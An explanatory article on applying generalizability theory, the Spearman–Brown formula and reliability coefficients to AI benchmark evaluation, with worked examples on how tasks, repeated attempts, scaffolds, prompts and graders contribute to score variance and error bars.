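# Generalizability theory and the Spearman–Brown formula in AI evaluation

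## Why the number of attempts overstates what a test shows

Generalizability theory is a branch of psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and other traits through tests. It splits the variation in test scores by source, so a tester can see how much comes from the people tested and how much from the choice of questions, the examiner or the day. The Spearman–Brown formula, half a century older, predicts how much more reliable a test becomes when it gets longer. Psychologists developed both for testing people. More recently, researchers have applied them to AI evaluations, where a model attempts a set of tasks and a grader (a person, another model or a program) scores each attempt.

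Suppose a model makes 10 separate attempts at each of 20 programming tasks, a program marks each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, and half of the 200 scores are passes. If the evaluator repeated the exercise with 20 new tasks of the same kind, the pass rate could move further from 50% than it would if the scores were independent, like 200 coin tosses, because the ten scores for each task all depend on that task. If a task requires a software library that the model knows well, most of the ten attempts will pass, and if it requires a trick that the model tends to miss, most will fail. After the first few attempts at a task, the rest add little information about anything except that task.

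If the model always passes some tasks and always fails the others, the other nine attempts at each task repeat the first result, so the 200 scores contain only 20 independent observations. If the model instead has the same 50% chance of passing every task on each attempt, all 200 scores are independent. Most evaluations fall somewhere between these extremes.

### Variance, standard error and correlation within a task

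The variance of a set of scores is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. For scores of 0 and 1 with a pass rate of p, the variance is p(1 − p), so 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%. An evaluator usually cares more about the spread of the mean itself: over many imagined reruns, each with fresh tasks and fresh attempts, how widely would the pass rate vary? The standard deviation of the mean over such reruns is its standard error. For N independent scores with variance σ²,

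standard error = √(σ² / N)

With 200 independent scores, the standard error is √(0.25 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, would run from 43% to 57%.

Imagining fresh tasks is a choice, and the rest of the analysis depends on it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks evaluators to treat a test's questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of similar questions, since the skill of interest extends beyond the questions on the list. Each task in that larger set has its own long-run pass rate for a given model, and the between-task variance, σ²(between), is the variance of those rates. The within-task variance, σ²(within), is the variance of single attempts around their own task's rate, averaged over tasks. The two add up to the variance of a single attempt's score.

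Two attempts at the same task share that task's long-run rate and nothing else, so their covariance (the extent to which they move together) equals σ²(between). Dividing it by the total variance gives the correlation between them, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation coefficient, ICC or ρ:

ρ = σ²(between) / [σ²(between) + σ²(within)]

The correlation ρ is 0 when all tasks are equally hard for the model and 1 when the task alone determines the result of every attempt. In Miller's example, the long-run pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The between-task variance is then 1/12 and the within-task variance 1/6, so ρ is 1/3. Such a model has a one-in-two chance of passing a randomly chosen task, but after passing a task once, it has a two-in-three chance of passing it again.

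For n tasks with m attempts at each, the variance of the mean score is, as Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, set out,

variance of the mean = σ²(between) / n + σ²(within) / (n × m)

The number of attempts appears only in the second term. However large m grows, the first term stays where it was. Miller's evenly spread pass rates give these results:

| Design | Scores | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of independent scores |
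|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 1 attempt each | 20 | 11.2 | 20 |
| 20 tasks, 10 attempts each | 200 | 7.1 | 50 |
| 20 tasks, 1,000 attempts each | 20,000 | 6.5 | 60 |
| 200 tasks, 1 attempt each | 200 | 3.5 | 200 |

So the standard error for the 20 tasks with 10 attempts each is twice the coin-toss figure, and the 95% interval runs from 36% to 64%. Making 100 times as many attempts on the same 20 tasks would barely narrow that interval.

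Measured correlations are often higher than Miller's 1/3. Mustahsan and colleagues ran models up to 64 times per question on the benchmarks GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES. With 20 tasks and 10 attempts each, the 200 scores would be equivalent to about 54 independent ones at the lowest ICC and about 25 at the highest. It is easy to count every attempt as independent, even for people who know the algebra. The same paper also contains a standard error that divides by the total number of attempts, as though ρ were zero, which is the kind of pooling Miller warns against.

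Confidence intervals are too narrow when they treat repeated attempts at the same task as independent. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested each model five times on each of 15 tasks. It computed intervals by resampling whole tasks, each with its five attempts, and reports that intervals computed over single attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower. Related tasks cause the same problem. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has several questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same correction increased it by only 10%. Because the correction varies this much, evaluators have to measure the correlation in their own data.

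The same is true of repeated grading. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of one item by the same model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, across 21 pairings of model and prompt on one benchmark.

With only 20 tasks, even the correct standard error is rough, because it depends on a between-task variance estimated from 20 values. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual confidence intervals when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points, and the warning also covers questions that come in groups.

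### Classical test theory and reliability

A standard error describes the uncertainty in one model's score. Testers often want to tell test-takers apart, and psychometrics grew up around that problem. Its oldest framework, classical test theory, starts from a single equation:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. Brennan (2004), in *Some Perspectives on Inconsistencies Among Measurement Models*, calls the model deceptively simple, since nobody can observe either term on the right. The theory therefore defines T as the average score that a test-taker would get over endless replications of the test. The error then averages out to zero, and most versions of the theory assume that it has no correlation with the true score. It follows that the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors, and this allows a definition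 of reliability:

reliability = σ²(T) / σ²(X) = σ²(T) / [σ²(T) + σ²(E)]

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects true differences between the people or models tested. At a reliability of 0.9, a tenth of the variance is noise. The standard error of measurement, which gives the error bar on a score, is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability). In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, the scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The standard error of measurement is about 1.6 points, and the 95% interval extends about 3.2 points either way. Two models closer together than that may well swap ranks when someone repeats the test.

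In *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, Lee and Harris (2025) point out that the true score is an average over replications and may not capture the skill the test is meant to measure. For example, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is perfectly reliable but inaccurate. There is also no single correct definition of a replication. For an AI model, it could mean running the same tasks again, writing new tasks, or giving the same answers to another grader. Each choice defines a different true score, and so a different reliability for the same benchmark. Lee and Harris leave the choice to the investigator, who should base it on what the scores are for.

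The theory's main limit is that it combines every kind of error into a single term, E. For example, two evaluations of the same models might both have a true-score variance of 60 and an error variance of 40, and so a reliability of 0.60. In evaluation A, 35 of the 40 units of error variance come from the particular tasks and 5 from the grader. In evaluation B, these figures are reversed. Doubling the number of tasks halves only the part that comes from tasks, so reliability rises to 0.73 in A but only to 0.62 in B, where adding a second grader would have raised it more. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.75 for both because it assumes that a longer test averages out all error alike. An evaluator who knows only the total error variance of 40 can't tell whether to add tasks, attempts or graders.

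A single error term can also leave out real error. Lee and Harris describe an investigator who wants to know how stable the ranking of applicants would be on another day with other questions, but who estimates reliability from a single sitting. The data contain no day-to-day variation, so the estimate will probably be too high. Similarly, an AI evaluation with a single grader or a single prompt can't measure variation between graders or prompts, so its estimated reliability will probably be too high as well.

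### From Spearman and Brown to generalizability theory

The Spearman–Brown formula is named after Charles Spearman and William Brown, two British psychologists on poor terms with each other, who published it separately in the same journal in 1910. Testers used it for decades to predict how much more reliable a longer test would be. The tool for separating the sources of error, the analysis of variance, came from agricultural and experimental statistics. Ronald Fisher introduced it in 1925 as a way to attribute the variation in an experiment's results to the conditions the experimenter varied.

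Generalizability theory joined the two lines of work, partly by accident. In 1957 the American psychologist Lee Cronbach obtained funds to write a handbook of measurement theory with Goldine Gleser. Cronbach thought reliability was a settled subject and planned to cover it in the first few weeks. In a recollection that Brennan quotes, the project "never got past that topic", because respected papers on test reliability contradicted one another. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) identifies a 1963 article by Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser as the first on the new theory. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam gave it a full treatment in a 1972 book. Most researchers date the theory from the book, according to *G Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2022), although its authors did most of the work in the 1960s. Their main change was to replace the single E with several error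 terms, one for each source of error and each combination of sources, and to estimate the size of each from data.

### Why AI evaluators took it up

For years, AI developers mostly reported one number from one run. This became harder to defend as evaluations moved from multiple-choice questions to agents, which are models that take many steps and use tools to finish a task. An agent's score depends on the model, its scaffold (the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of steps), the prompt, chance events during the run and often another model that does the grading. Attempts also became expensive. Mustahsan and colleagues cut FRAMES from 824 questions to 50 because of cost, and ran their most expensive system 8 times per question instead of 64. An evaluator with a limited budget needs to know what to spend it on to reduce the error.

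Several groups applied psychometric tools to AI evaluation within about a year. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separated a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions, and showed that the second is more uncertain. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) built directly on generalizability theory and found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, one on the safety of model answers and one on political ideology. Messing's simulations also show that adding questions can make the usual confidence interval miss the true value more often, because the interval shrinks while the error from the choice of prompt and grader stays the same size. By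 October 2026, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) had applied the theory to 22 agent benchmarks because such scores now inform decisions about deployment.

Some of those decisions rest on a claim that a model cannot do something, such as carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Suppose all 200 attempts in the opening example fail. If the attempts were independent, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that the pass rate is below 1.5%, because a model with a higher rate would fail all 200 less than 5% of the time. But if the ten attempts at each task always give the same result, there are only 20 independent failures, and the evaluator can only say that the pass rate is below 14%. A model that can solve one in ten such tasks would still fail all 20 about one time in eight.

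The attempts may share other conditions besides their tasks, such as the scaffold. If the scaffold lacks a tool that every task requires, all 200 attempts will fail for that reason, and another 2,000 would too.

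## Splitting score variance among tasks, attempts, scaffolds, prompts and graders

The variance formula for tasks and attempts has no term for the scaffold, the prompt or the grader, so an evaluator can't use it to estimate how much the score is likely to move when one of these changes. Generalizability theory adds the missing terms, but the evaluator first has to decide what the score should measure and which changes to the test it should hold across.

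### Facets, conditions and universes

A facet is a source of variation in the measurement, such as tasks or graders, and each member of a facet is a condition. A test with 20 tasks and two scaffolds has 20 conditions of the task facet and two of the scaffold facet. The object of measurement is whatever the evaluator wants the scores to describe or tell apart. In education that is nearly always a student, and in AI evaluation it is usually a model. But Brennan (2003) points out in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* that any facet can take this role. A benchmark designer who wants to find the hardest tasks would make tasks the object of measurement and treat models as a facet.

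The choice of the object of measurement determines what counts as error. If a model works unusually well with one scaffold, the good match is an advantage for a company that will deploy the two together, but it distorts the ranking for a researcher who wants to rank models regardless of scaffold. Hardy and colleagues therefore analysed the same leaderboard data twice, once with the model as the object and once with the model and scaffold together. They also counted one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmarks that use AI models as graders, Anand (2026) made the prompt part of the object too. The study's 42 "systems" are 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Messing, by contrast, treats the wording of the prompt as a source of error.

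The evaluator also has to define two sets of conditions. The universe of admissible observations contains every combination that the evaluator would accept as a fair test. It might include any programming task of a certain kind, any scaffold in current use, any clearly worded prompt and any competent grader. The universe of generalization contains the conditions under which the score must hold for a particular decision, and it can be narrower. A company that will run a model only in its own scaffold needs the score to hold for new tasks but doesn't need it to hold for new scaffolds.

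The universe score is the average score an object would get over the whole universe of generalization. It corresponds to the true score in classical test theory. The same model has one universe score for the company's scaffold and another for all scaffolds in current use. Hardy and colleagues define their universe as tasks like those in each benchmark, and scaffolds and benchmarks like the contemporary ones in their data. They add that generalizing to more tasks of the same kind does not establish that a benchmark represents real-world use.

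### Crossed and nested facets

Two facets are crossed if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other, as when an evaluator runs every scaffold on every task. A facet is nested in another if each of its conditions occurs with only one condition of the other. Psychometricians write "×" for crossed and ":" for nested. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, gives an example of each. In a test of clinical skills, the same two experts rated every student at all five stations, so students, stations and experts were crossed. In TOEFL, an English test, different raters marked each student's answer to each writing task, so raters were nested in student–task pairs.

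In AI evaluation, each attempt is always nested within one combination of task, scaffold and prompt. The third attempt at one task does not correspond to the third attempt at another. Graders can be crossed with attempts, because two graders can read the record of the same attempt.

Nesting makes some effects impossible to separate. Suppose each task has its own pair of graders. If one pair gives low marks, they may be strict in general or strict only about this kind of task, and the scores fit both explanations. The variance between graders within a task is then the sum of general grader variance and task × grader variance. If each task has only one grader, neither variance can be separated from differences in task difficulty.

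Nesting graders within tasks can also reduce the error in an average score. *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (Brennan, 2017) compares a single automated scoring engine with a separate rater for each prompt in a hypothetical essay exam. The single engine left more error because its quirks affected every mark, while the separate raters' quirks partly averaged out. Crossing graders with tasks is the better design for measuring how graders differ, but an evaluator who only wants a good average may do better with a different grader for each task.

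Many data sets are only partly crossed. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results that Hardy and colleagues used, covers 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. On USACO, a competitive programming benchmark, 13 models and two scaffolds appear in 14 pairings, so only one model can have run with both scaffolds. Any comparison of the two scaffolds on the same model depends on that model alone.

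### The score as a sum of effects

Imagine that only two tasks and two scaffolds exist. One scaffold gives the model a web browser, and one of the tasks requires a web search. Over endless attempts, the model's average scores out of 10 are:

| | Scaffold with browser | Scaffold without browser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task that requires a search | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Task that requires no search | 4 | 4 | 4 |
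| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The grand mean, μ, is 5. The main effect of a condition is its own average minus the grand mean, so it is +1 for the search task, −1 for the other task, +1 for the browser scaffold and −1 for the other scaffold. If nothing else mattered, the search task with the browser would score 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. It scores 8, and the extra point is an interaction: the browser adds four points on the search task and nothing on the other. In general, for task t and scaffold s,

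X(ts) = μ + ν(t) + ν(s) + ν(ts)

where

ν(t) = average for task t − μ

ν(s) = average for scaffold s − μ

ν(ts) = X(ts) − average for task t − average for scaffold s + μ

This holds for any set of scores, because the averages cancel when the effects are added together.

The variance of the scores is the average of (X − μ)², which is the average of [ν(t) + ν(s) + ν(ts)]². Multiplying out the square gives the square of each effect and twice the product of each pair of effects. The products all average to zero, for two reasons:

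- **Task effect times scaffold effect:** if every task meets every scaffold, or if the evaluator draws tasks and scaffolds independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages. Main effects average to zero by definition.
- **Main effect times interaction:** for any one task, the task effect is a constant and the interactions average to zero over the scaffolds, so their product does too. The same argument works for each scaffold.

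Only the squares remain, and the variances add:

σ²(X) = σ²(t) + σ²(s) + σ²(ts)

In the example, the four scores differ from the grand mean by 3, −1, −1 and −1, so their variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 3. The tasks, the scaffolds and their interaction each contribute 1 to this variance, and these contributions are called variance components.

This result requires only that the effects be uncorrelated, which mostly follows from how the theory defines them and from random sampling. Brennan stresses that it does not require normal distributions. Messing makes the stronger assumption that the effects are mutually independent, as do Hardy and colleagues.

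The sum no longer gives the total variance if the evaluator matches scaffolds to tasks. Suppose the evaluator runs the search task only with the browser and the other task only without it. The scores are 8 and 4, and their variance is 4 instead of 3 because the harder task now always occurs with the harder scaffold condition.

### What each component means in an AI test

The same steps work with more facets. If tasks, scaffolds, prompts and graders are all crossed, and attempts are nested in the combination of task, scaffold and prompt, a score is the grand mean plus 17 effects. The running example for the following sections is a hypothetical evaluation of one model, scored from 0 to 10, in which nine of these effects have a variance above zero:

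| Component | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.55 | Some tasks are harder for the model than others |
| Scaffold | 0.20 | Some scaffolds raise the model's average over all tasks |
| Prompt | 0.02 | Some wordings raise the average over all tasks |
| Grader | 0.08 | Some graders are more lenient than others |
| Task × scaffold | 0.30 | A scaffold helps on some tasks and not on others |
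| Task × prompt | 0.05 | A wording helps on some tasks and not on others |
| Task × grader | 0.10 | A grader is lenient on some tasks and strict on others |
| Attempt | 2.60 | The model does better on some attempts than on others under identical settings |
| Attempt × grader | 0.40 | Graders disagree about a particular attempt |
| All others | 0 | |
| Total | 4.30 | |

These variances are for single scores, in which one grader marks one attempt once. Taking their square roots converts them to points on the scale. Scaffolds typically move the model's average by about 0.45 points, while chance moves the score of a single attempt by about 1.6 points.

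A factor can have a small main effect but large interactions, because gains under some conditions cancel losses under others. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety results across six models. But on the same questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one scaffold lowered one model's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised another's by 18.8.

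That case is an interaction between model and scaffold, which the running example leaves out because it has only one model. The example's scaffold component therefore combines how good each scaffold is for models in general with how well it suits this model. Its task component likewise combines general difficulty with this model's own strengths and weaknesses. Someone comparing models would need to separate these effects, but that isn't necessary when every claim is about this one model.

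Stanford AIMS Lab shows that, for pass/fail scores, the attempt component of the variance is the average of P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a pass under a given combination of conditions.

The attempt × grader component also contains each grader's own inconsistency, since a grader might give the same attempt a different mark on a second reading. Separating this from disagreement between graders requires each grader to mark the same attempt more than once. When Anand had AI graders mark each answer three times, the service that passed on the requests returned a stored copy of the first response in 99.8% of cases, so the graders appeared perfectly consistent until Anand noticed.

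### Random and fixed facets

A facet is random if its tested conditions stand for a larger set, and fixed if they are the only ones of interest. Evaluators rarely draw tasks or scaffolds at random from a complete list, and Brennan grants that the sampling assumption is seldom literally true but calls it a useful idealization. Evaluators can decide whether a facet is random or fixed by imagining a repeat of the evaluation. The scaffold facet is random if the repeat could use different scaffolds, and fixed if it would have to use the same ones. For example, every version of an essay exam might contain one narrative and one persuasive prompt, with new prompts each time. The prompt types are then fixed and the prompts are random.

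Fixing a facet makes the same scores look more reliable. In an example from Brennan, students answer three essay prompts and two raters mark each answer. The reliability for comparing students is 0.74 if the prompts are random and 0.88 if they are fixed. Some students do better on some prompts than on others, and this variation counts as error if the prompts are random but as a real difference between students if they are fixed. The higher figure supports no conclusion about how the students would do on other prompts. If an evaluator fixed every facet, the error would be zero by definition, so at least one facet has to be random.

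Tasks and temperature are easier to classify as random or fixed than graders and scaffolds are. Tasks nearly always count as random, as Miller advises. Messing treats temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, as fixed because the evaluator chooses its value, as a researcher chooses a dose.

Messing also treats AI graders as fixed, because researchers choose them deliberately and generally don't want to generalize to a population of models. Discussing the same question for automated scoring engines, Brennan notes that an engine's owner may care only about that engine, but a user may reasonably worry about how any single engine would perform. Evaluators choose tasks deliberately too, so deliberate choice doesn't settle whether graders should be treated as fixed. The wording of the claim is a better guide. A fixed grader is enough to support "this grader rated the model's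 answers as safe", but "the model's answers are safe" implies that other competent graders would agree. Messing's confidence intervals nevertheless allow for new graders, so they are too wide when the target is a fixed panel, containing the true value 99% to 100% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

An evaluator who treats graders as random still has to say which graders belong to the universe. Anand used nine, including a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a copy of another grader reached through a different provider. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the reliability of a single grader's scores could not exceed 0.60, however many tasks were used. When Anand kept only the six current graders, the limit rose to 0.80. According to Anand, researchers do not state in published work which universe of graders they assume, so readers can't know which limit applies.

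The choice also affects comparisons between AI graders and people. Brennan objects that studies of scoring engines usually treat the engine as fixed and the human raters as random, which favors the engine because only the human marks are then treated as subject to error. A fairer study would train the engine on several samples of essays and count the resulting variation in its scores as error. An evaluator could vary an AI grader's instructions or model version in the same way.

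Scaffolds are fixed when a company tests the product it will ship. Hardy and colleagues treat them as random for claims about a model in general. Messing does too, and counts each scaffold as a variant of the prompt because it sets the system prompt, the tools and the loop of steps. But the larger set that the tested scaffolds represent is hard to define, since developers keep inventing new scaffolds and the popular ones tend to resemble each other.

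Some scaffolds also change the test. Messing requires all variants of a prompt to keep the same task, inserted content and answer format. One scaffold that Gringras tested splits a question into parts for separate model calls and often drops the multiple-choice options, so the model answers an open-ended question in those calls. Under Messing's rule, that scaffold would not belong in the same universe as the others. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do also needs its score with the best scaffold rather than an average over scaffolds.

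### Hidden facets

A facet is hidden if the evaluation includes only one of its conditions. Brennan calls this "the problem of one". The single condition affects every score, so no analysis of those scores can isolate its influence. The analysis treats the facet as fixed, whatever the evaluator intended.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example makes several attempts at each task but uses one scaffold, one prompt and one grader. The effects fall into three groups:

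| Group | Effects | Variance in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every score | Scaffold, prompt, grader | None |
| Differ between tasks | Task, task × scaffold, task × prompt, task × grader | 0.55 + 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 1.00 |
| Differ between attempts at a task | Attempt, attempt × grader | 2.60 + 0.40 = 3.00 |

The evaluator therefore finds a task variance of 1.00, an attempt variance of 3.00 and an intraclass correlation of 1.00 / (1.00 + 3.00) = 0.25. These figures are averages over the scaffolds, prompts and graders the evaluator might have picked, and any particular choice could give somewhat different ones. With only one attempt at each task, the evaluator could not separate even task variance from attempt variance and would find only their total, 4.00.

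The task variance of 1.00 is nearly twice the true figure of 0.55. Most of the excess is task × scaffold variance, which is counted as task variance because some tasks that seem hard for the model are hard only with this scaffold. In the browser example, the two tasks are four points apart with the browser scaffold but equally hard with the other one.

The evaluator can't detect the scaffold's, prompt's and grader's own effects from the data. The variances of these effects add up to 0.30. If a second evaluator tested the same model with a different scaffold, prompt and grader, the difference between the two average scores would have a variance of 0.60, or a standard deviation of about 0.77 points, even if both used unlimited tasks and attempts. Neither evaluator could detect this problem from their own data.

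Repeating a reliability study doesn't correct a flaw that every repetition shares. Brennan describes a testing organization that calls its essay scoring highly reliable because two raters agreed closely in many separate studies. Each study used a single essay prompt, so a student's luck with that prompt was counted as ability, and averaging the studies doesn't remove this error. Averaging reliability figures from ten AI laboratories would have the same problem if each laboratory used only its own scaffold.

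The remedy is to include at least two conditions of the hidden facet. The evaluator in the running example could run a second scaffold on the same tasks, with the same prompt and grader. Two attempts at a task would then have a covariance of 1.00 if they used the same scaffold, but only 0.70 if they used different scaffolds, because they would share everything except the task × scaffold effect. The difference of 0.30 is the task × scaffold variance. The gap between the two scaffolds' averages also gives a first estimate of the scaffold variance, but a very rough one because it comes from a single pair. Brennan notes that such an extra study can be useful even if it is smaller than the main one.

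If nobody has done such a study, and a random facet is confounded with a fixed one, Brennan recommends reporting a range of reliability estimates. A hypothetical exam has two fixed types of essay prompt, one prompt of each type and a single scoring engine. An analyst can't tell from the scores whether a student did well because of the type or the particular prompt. The reliability is 0.60 if the analyst treats both as random and 0.81 if the analyst treats both as fixed. The correct figure is 0.69, but calculating it requires data from more than one prompt of each type.

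## Comparing models and stating one model's level need different error terms

Which variance components count as error depends on the claim. If an evaluator happens to pick unusually hard tasks, all the models score lower by about the same amount, so their ranking can still be right. But an estimate such as "this model passes 30% of tasks of this kind" will be too low. Generalizability theory therefore distinguishes relative error, which matters for comparing models tested under the same conditions, from absolute error, which matters for stating one model's level.

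### Which effects cancel in a comparison

Suppose several models each make one attempt at the same n tasks, and the same k graders mark every attempt. Models are then crossed with tasks and with graders, and a single score is

X = μ + ν(model) + ν(task) + ν(grader) + ν(model × task) + ν(model × grader) + ν(task × grader) + ν(model × task × grader)

When each model attempts each task only once, the model × task effect includes luck in the attempt, and the last effect includes a grader's misreading of that attempt.

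The model's universe score is μ + ν(model). Its average on the test differs from this by the other six effects, averaged over the tasks and graders in the test. That difference is the absolute error, Δ. Averaging N uncorrelated effects divides their variance by N, so

σ²(Δ) = [σ²(task) + σ²(model × task)] / n + [σ²(grader) + σ²(model × grader)] / k + [σ²(task × grader) + σ²(model × task × grader)] / (n × k)

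To compare two models, the evaluator subtracts one average from the other. Both averages contain μ and the same task, grader and task × grader effects, so these disappear in the subtraction. Only the interactions that involve a model can distort the difference. They make up the relative error, δ:

σ²(δ) = σ²(model × task) / n + σ²(model × grader) / k + σ²(model × task × grader) / (n × k)

Each of the two models has its own interactions, so, as Anand points out, the error in the difference between their scores has a variance of 2σ²(δ). This is an average over pairs of models. Many of the same tasks are probably unusually easy for two versions of the same model, in which case part of their interactions cancels too. An evaluator comparing one particular pair can subtract the two scores on each task and measure the variance of the differences directly.

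For example, suppose model A has a universe score of 5.0 and model B has 4.0, and the chosen tasks are 1.2 points harder than average for both. With no other error, the models score 3.8 and 2.8. The gap is still one point, but A appears to miss a threshold of 4.0 even though its universe score is a full point above it. A strict grader has the same effect. Stanford AIMS Lab describes two judges who rank models identically, although one gives 4s and 5s where the other gives 2s and 3s. Either judge can be used to rank models, as long as the same judge scores all of them.

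Task difficulty cancels out of a comparison between models only if it lowers every model's score by the same number of points. If A outscores B on easier tasks but both score zero on harder ones, the gap disappears because A has lost more points than B. This is an interaction between model and task.

Task difficulty doesn't cancel either when each model gets its own sample of tasks. The tasks are then nested in models, and NCME's module shows that relative error becomes as large as absolute error. This applies to comparing a new model's score on a refreshed benchmark with an old model's score on the previous version, or a model's score with a human score on different tasks.

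### The generalizability and dependability coefficients

Each kind of error has its own reliability coefficient. The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², uses relative error, and the dependability coefficient, Φ, uses absolute error:

Eρ² = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(δ)]

Φ = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(Δ)]

Eρ² and Φ both run from 0 to 1, and Φ is never higher than Eρ² because absolute error includes all of the relative error. Eρ² corresponds to reliability in classical test theory. According to Brennan, it approximately equals the expected correlation between the same models' scores on two tests, each with its own random draw of tasks and graders. Classical theory has no separate counterpart to Φ because it assumes that alternate versions of a test are equally hard.

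Take a benchmark that a program marks automatically, so that tasks are the only facet. The variance between models is 0.50, the variance between tasks is 1.50, and the model × task interaction and leftover chance variation together come to 2.00. With 20 tasks,

σ²(δ) = 2.00 / 20 = 0.100, so Eρ² = 0.50 / 0.600 = 0.83

σ²(Δ) = (1.50 + 2.00) / 20 = 0.175, so Φ = 0.50 / 0.675 = 0.74

With 100 tasks, Eρ² would be 0.96 and Φ would be 0.93, because differences in task difficulty average out. A grader's leniency doesn't average out over tasks, so with one lenient grader the absolute error would stay large however many tasks were added. Even with several graders, the gap between the two coefficients may be wide. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored calls on 13 qualities, and the average of their scores had a mean Eρ² of 0.84 but a mean Φ of 0.72. For integrity, one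 of the 13 qualities, Eρ² was 0.76 and Φ was 0.51.

AI researchers don't use the names of these coefficients consistently. Stanford AIMS Lab first defines the "generalizability coefficient" as the models' share of total variance, including variance between tasks, but later in the same chapter uses the name for the ratio with relative error. For a single task in the example above, the first definition gives 0.13 and the second gives 0.20. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses the name for the ratio with absolute error, and adds "index of dependability" in brackets. Readers have to check the formula before comparing coefficients from different papers.

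### The same test with a closer group of models

Now suppose that the evaluator runs the same 20 tasks on a group of models that are much closer in ability, so that the variance between models is 0.05 instead of 0.50. The error variances stay the same:

| | Varied group | Close group |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Relative error variance | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Absolute error variance | 0.175 | 0.175 |
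| Eρ² | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Φ | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The test measures each model as precisely as before, but the differences between the models are now small compared with the error. Bringing Eρ² back to 0.83 would take 200 tasks. A reliability coefficient therefore depends on both the test and the population of models, and a benchmark that reliably separates weak models from strong ones may be unable to rank the strong ones.

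Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, isolated this effect in a simulation where the objects of measurement were written answers instead of models. Zhu fixed a simulated grader's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. The reliability coefficient, which for right-or-wrong scores is the usual estimate of Eρ², rose from 0.01 to 0.68. Someone who judged the grader by this coefficient would have called it useless in one case and passable in the other. Zhu therefore criticizes a study by Choi and colleagues for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to be a judge.

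Real benchmarks also separate models less well when the models are close. On MT-Bench, differences between Anand's 42 systems accounted for 4.5% of the variance in scores, but only 2.8% when the systems were built on ten current frontier models. On a set of tasks that Anand chose because they separated systems well, the share fell from 16.6% to 1.9%. It fell much less on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended questions, from 19.2% to 15.7%. Unlike in the example above, the interaction variances can also change with the group, because they too are averages over the models tested.

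Anand recommends reporting the smallest difference between two models that would be statistically significant:

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

In the 20-task example this is 0.88 points for both groups. If the models' abilities follow a normal distribution, about 38% of pairs in the varied group truly differ by more than that, compared with fewer than 1% in the close group. The name is a slight overstatement, because a true difference of exactly 0.88 points would produce a significant result only half the time.

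The minimum detectable difference is also easier to estimate than Eρ², because its formula doesn't contain the variance between models. Anand had tens of thousands of scores for estimating the error, but only 42 systems for estimating how much systems differ. The 95% interval was about ±7% for the detectable difference and more than ±100% for the variance between systems.

### When the claim is about one model

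A developer deciding whether to release a model may need to know only that model's level. With only one model, there is no variance between models, which is the numerator of both Eρ² and Φ. The developer could test other models to estimate that variance, but either coefficient would then depend on which models were tested.

The number to report is the absolute standard error, σ(Δ). It is in the same units as the score, and Lee and Harris note that the standard error of measurement is relatively insensitive to the group tested. The evaluator can also estimate it from one model's scores, even though one model's scores aren't enough to tell whether a task is hard for all models or only for this one, because both kinds of difficulty count as absolute error. In the 20-task example, the variance of one model's scores across tasks would typically be 1.50 + 2.00 = 3.50. Dividing by 20 gives an error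 variance of 0.175 again, so the standard error is 0.42 points and the 95% interval extends 0.82 points either side of the score.

A particular model may vary more or less than the average model, so its own standard error is better than one averaged over a group. Lee and Harris call this a conditional standard error. The difference is greatest near the ends of the scale. For pass/fail scores, the variance falls from 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% to about 0.02 at 2%. At zero passes the estimated standard error is zero, which is too small. The evaluator then needs an upper limit on the pass rate instead, as in the opening example of 200 failures.

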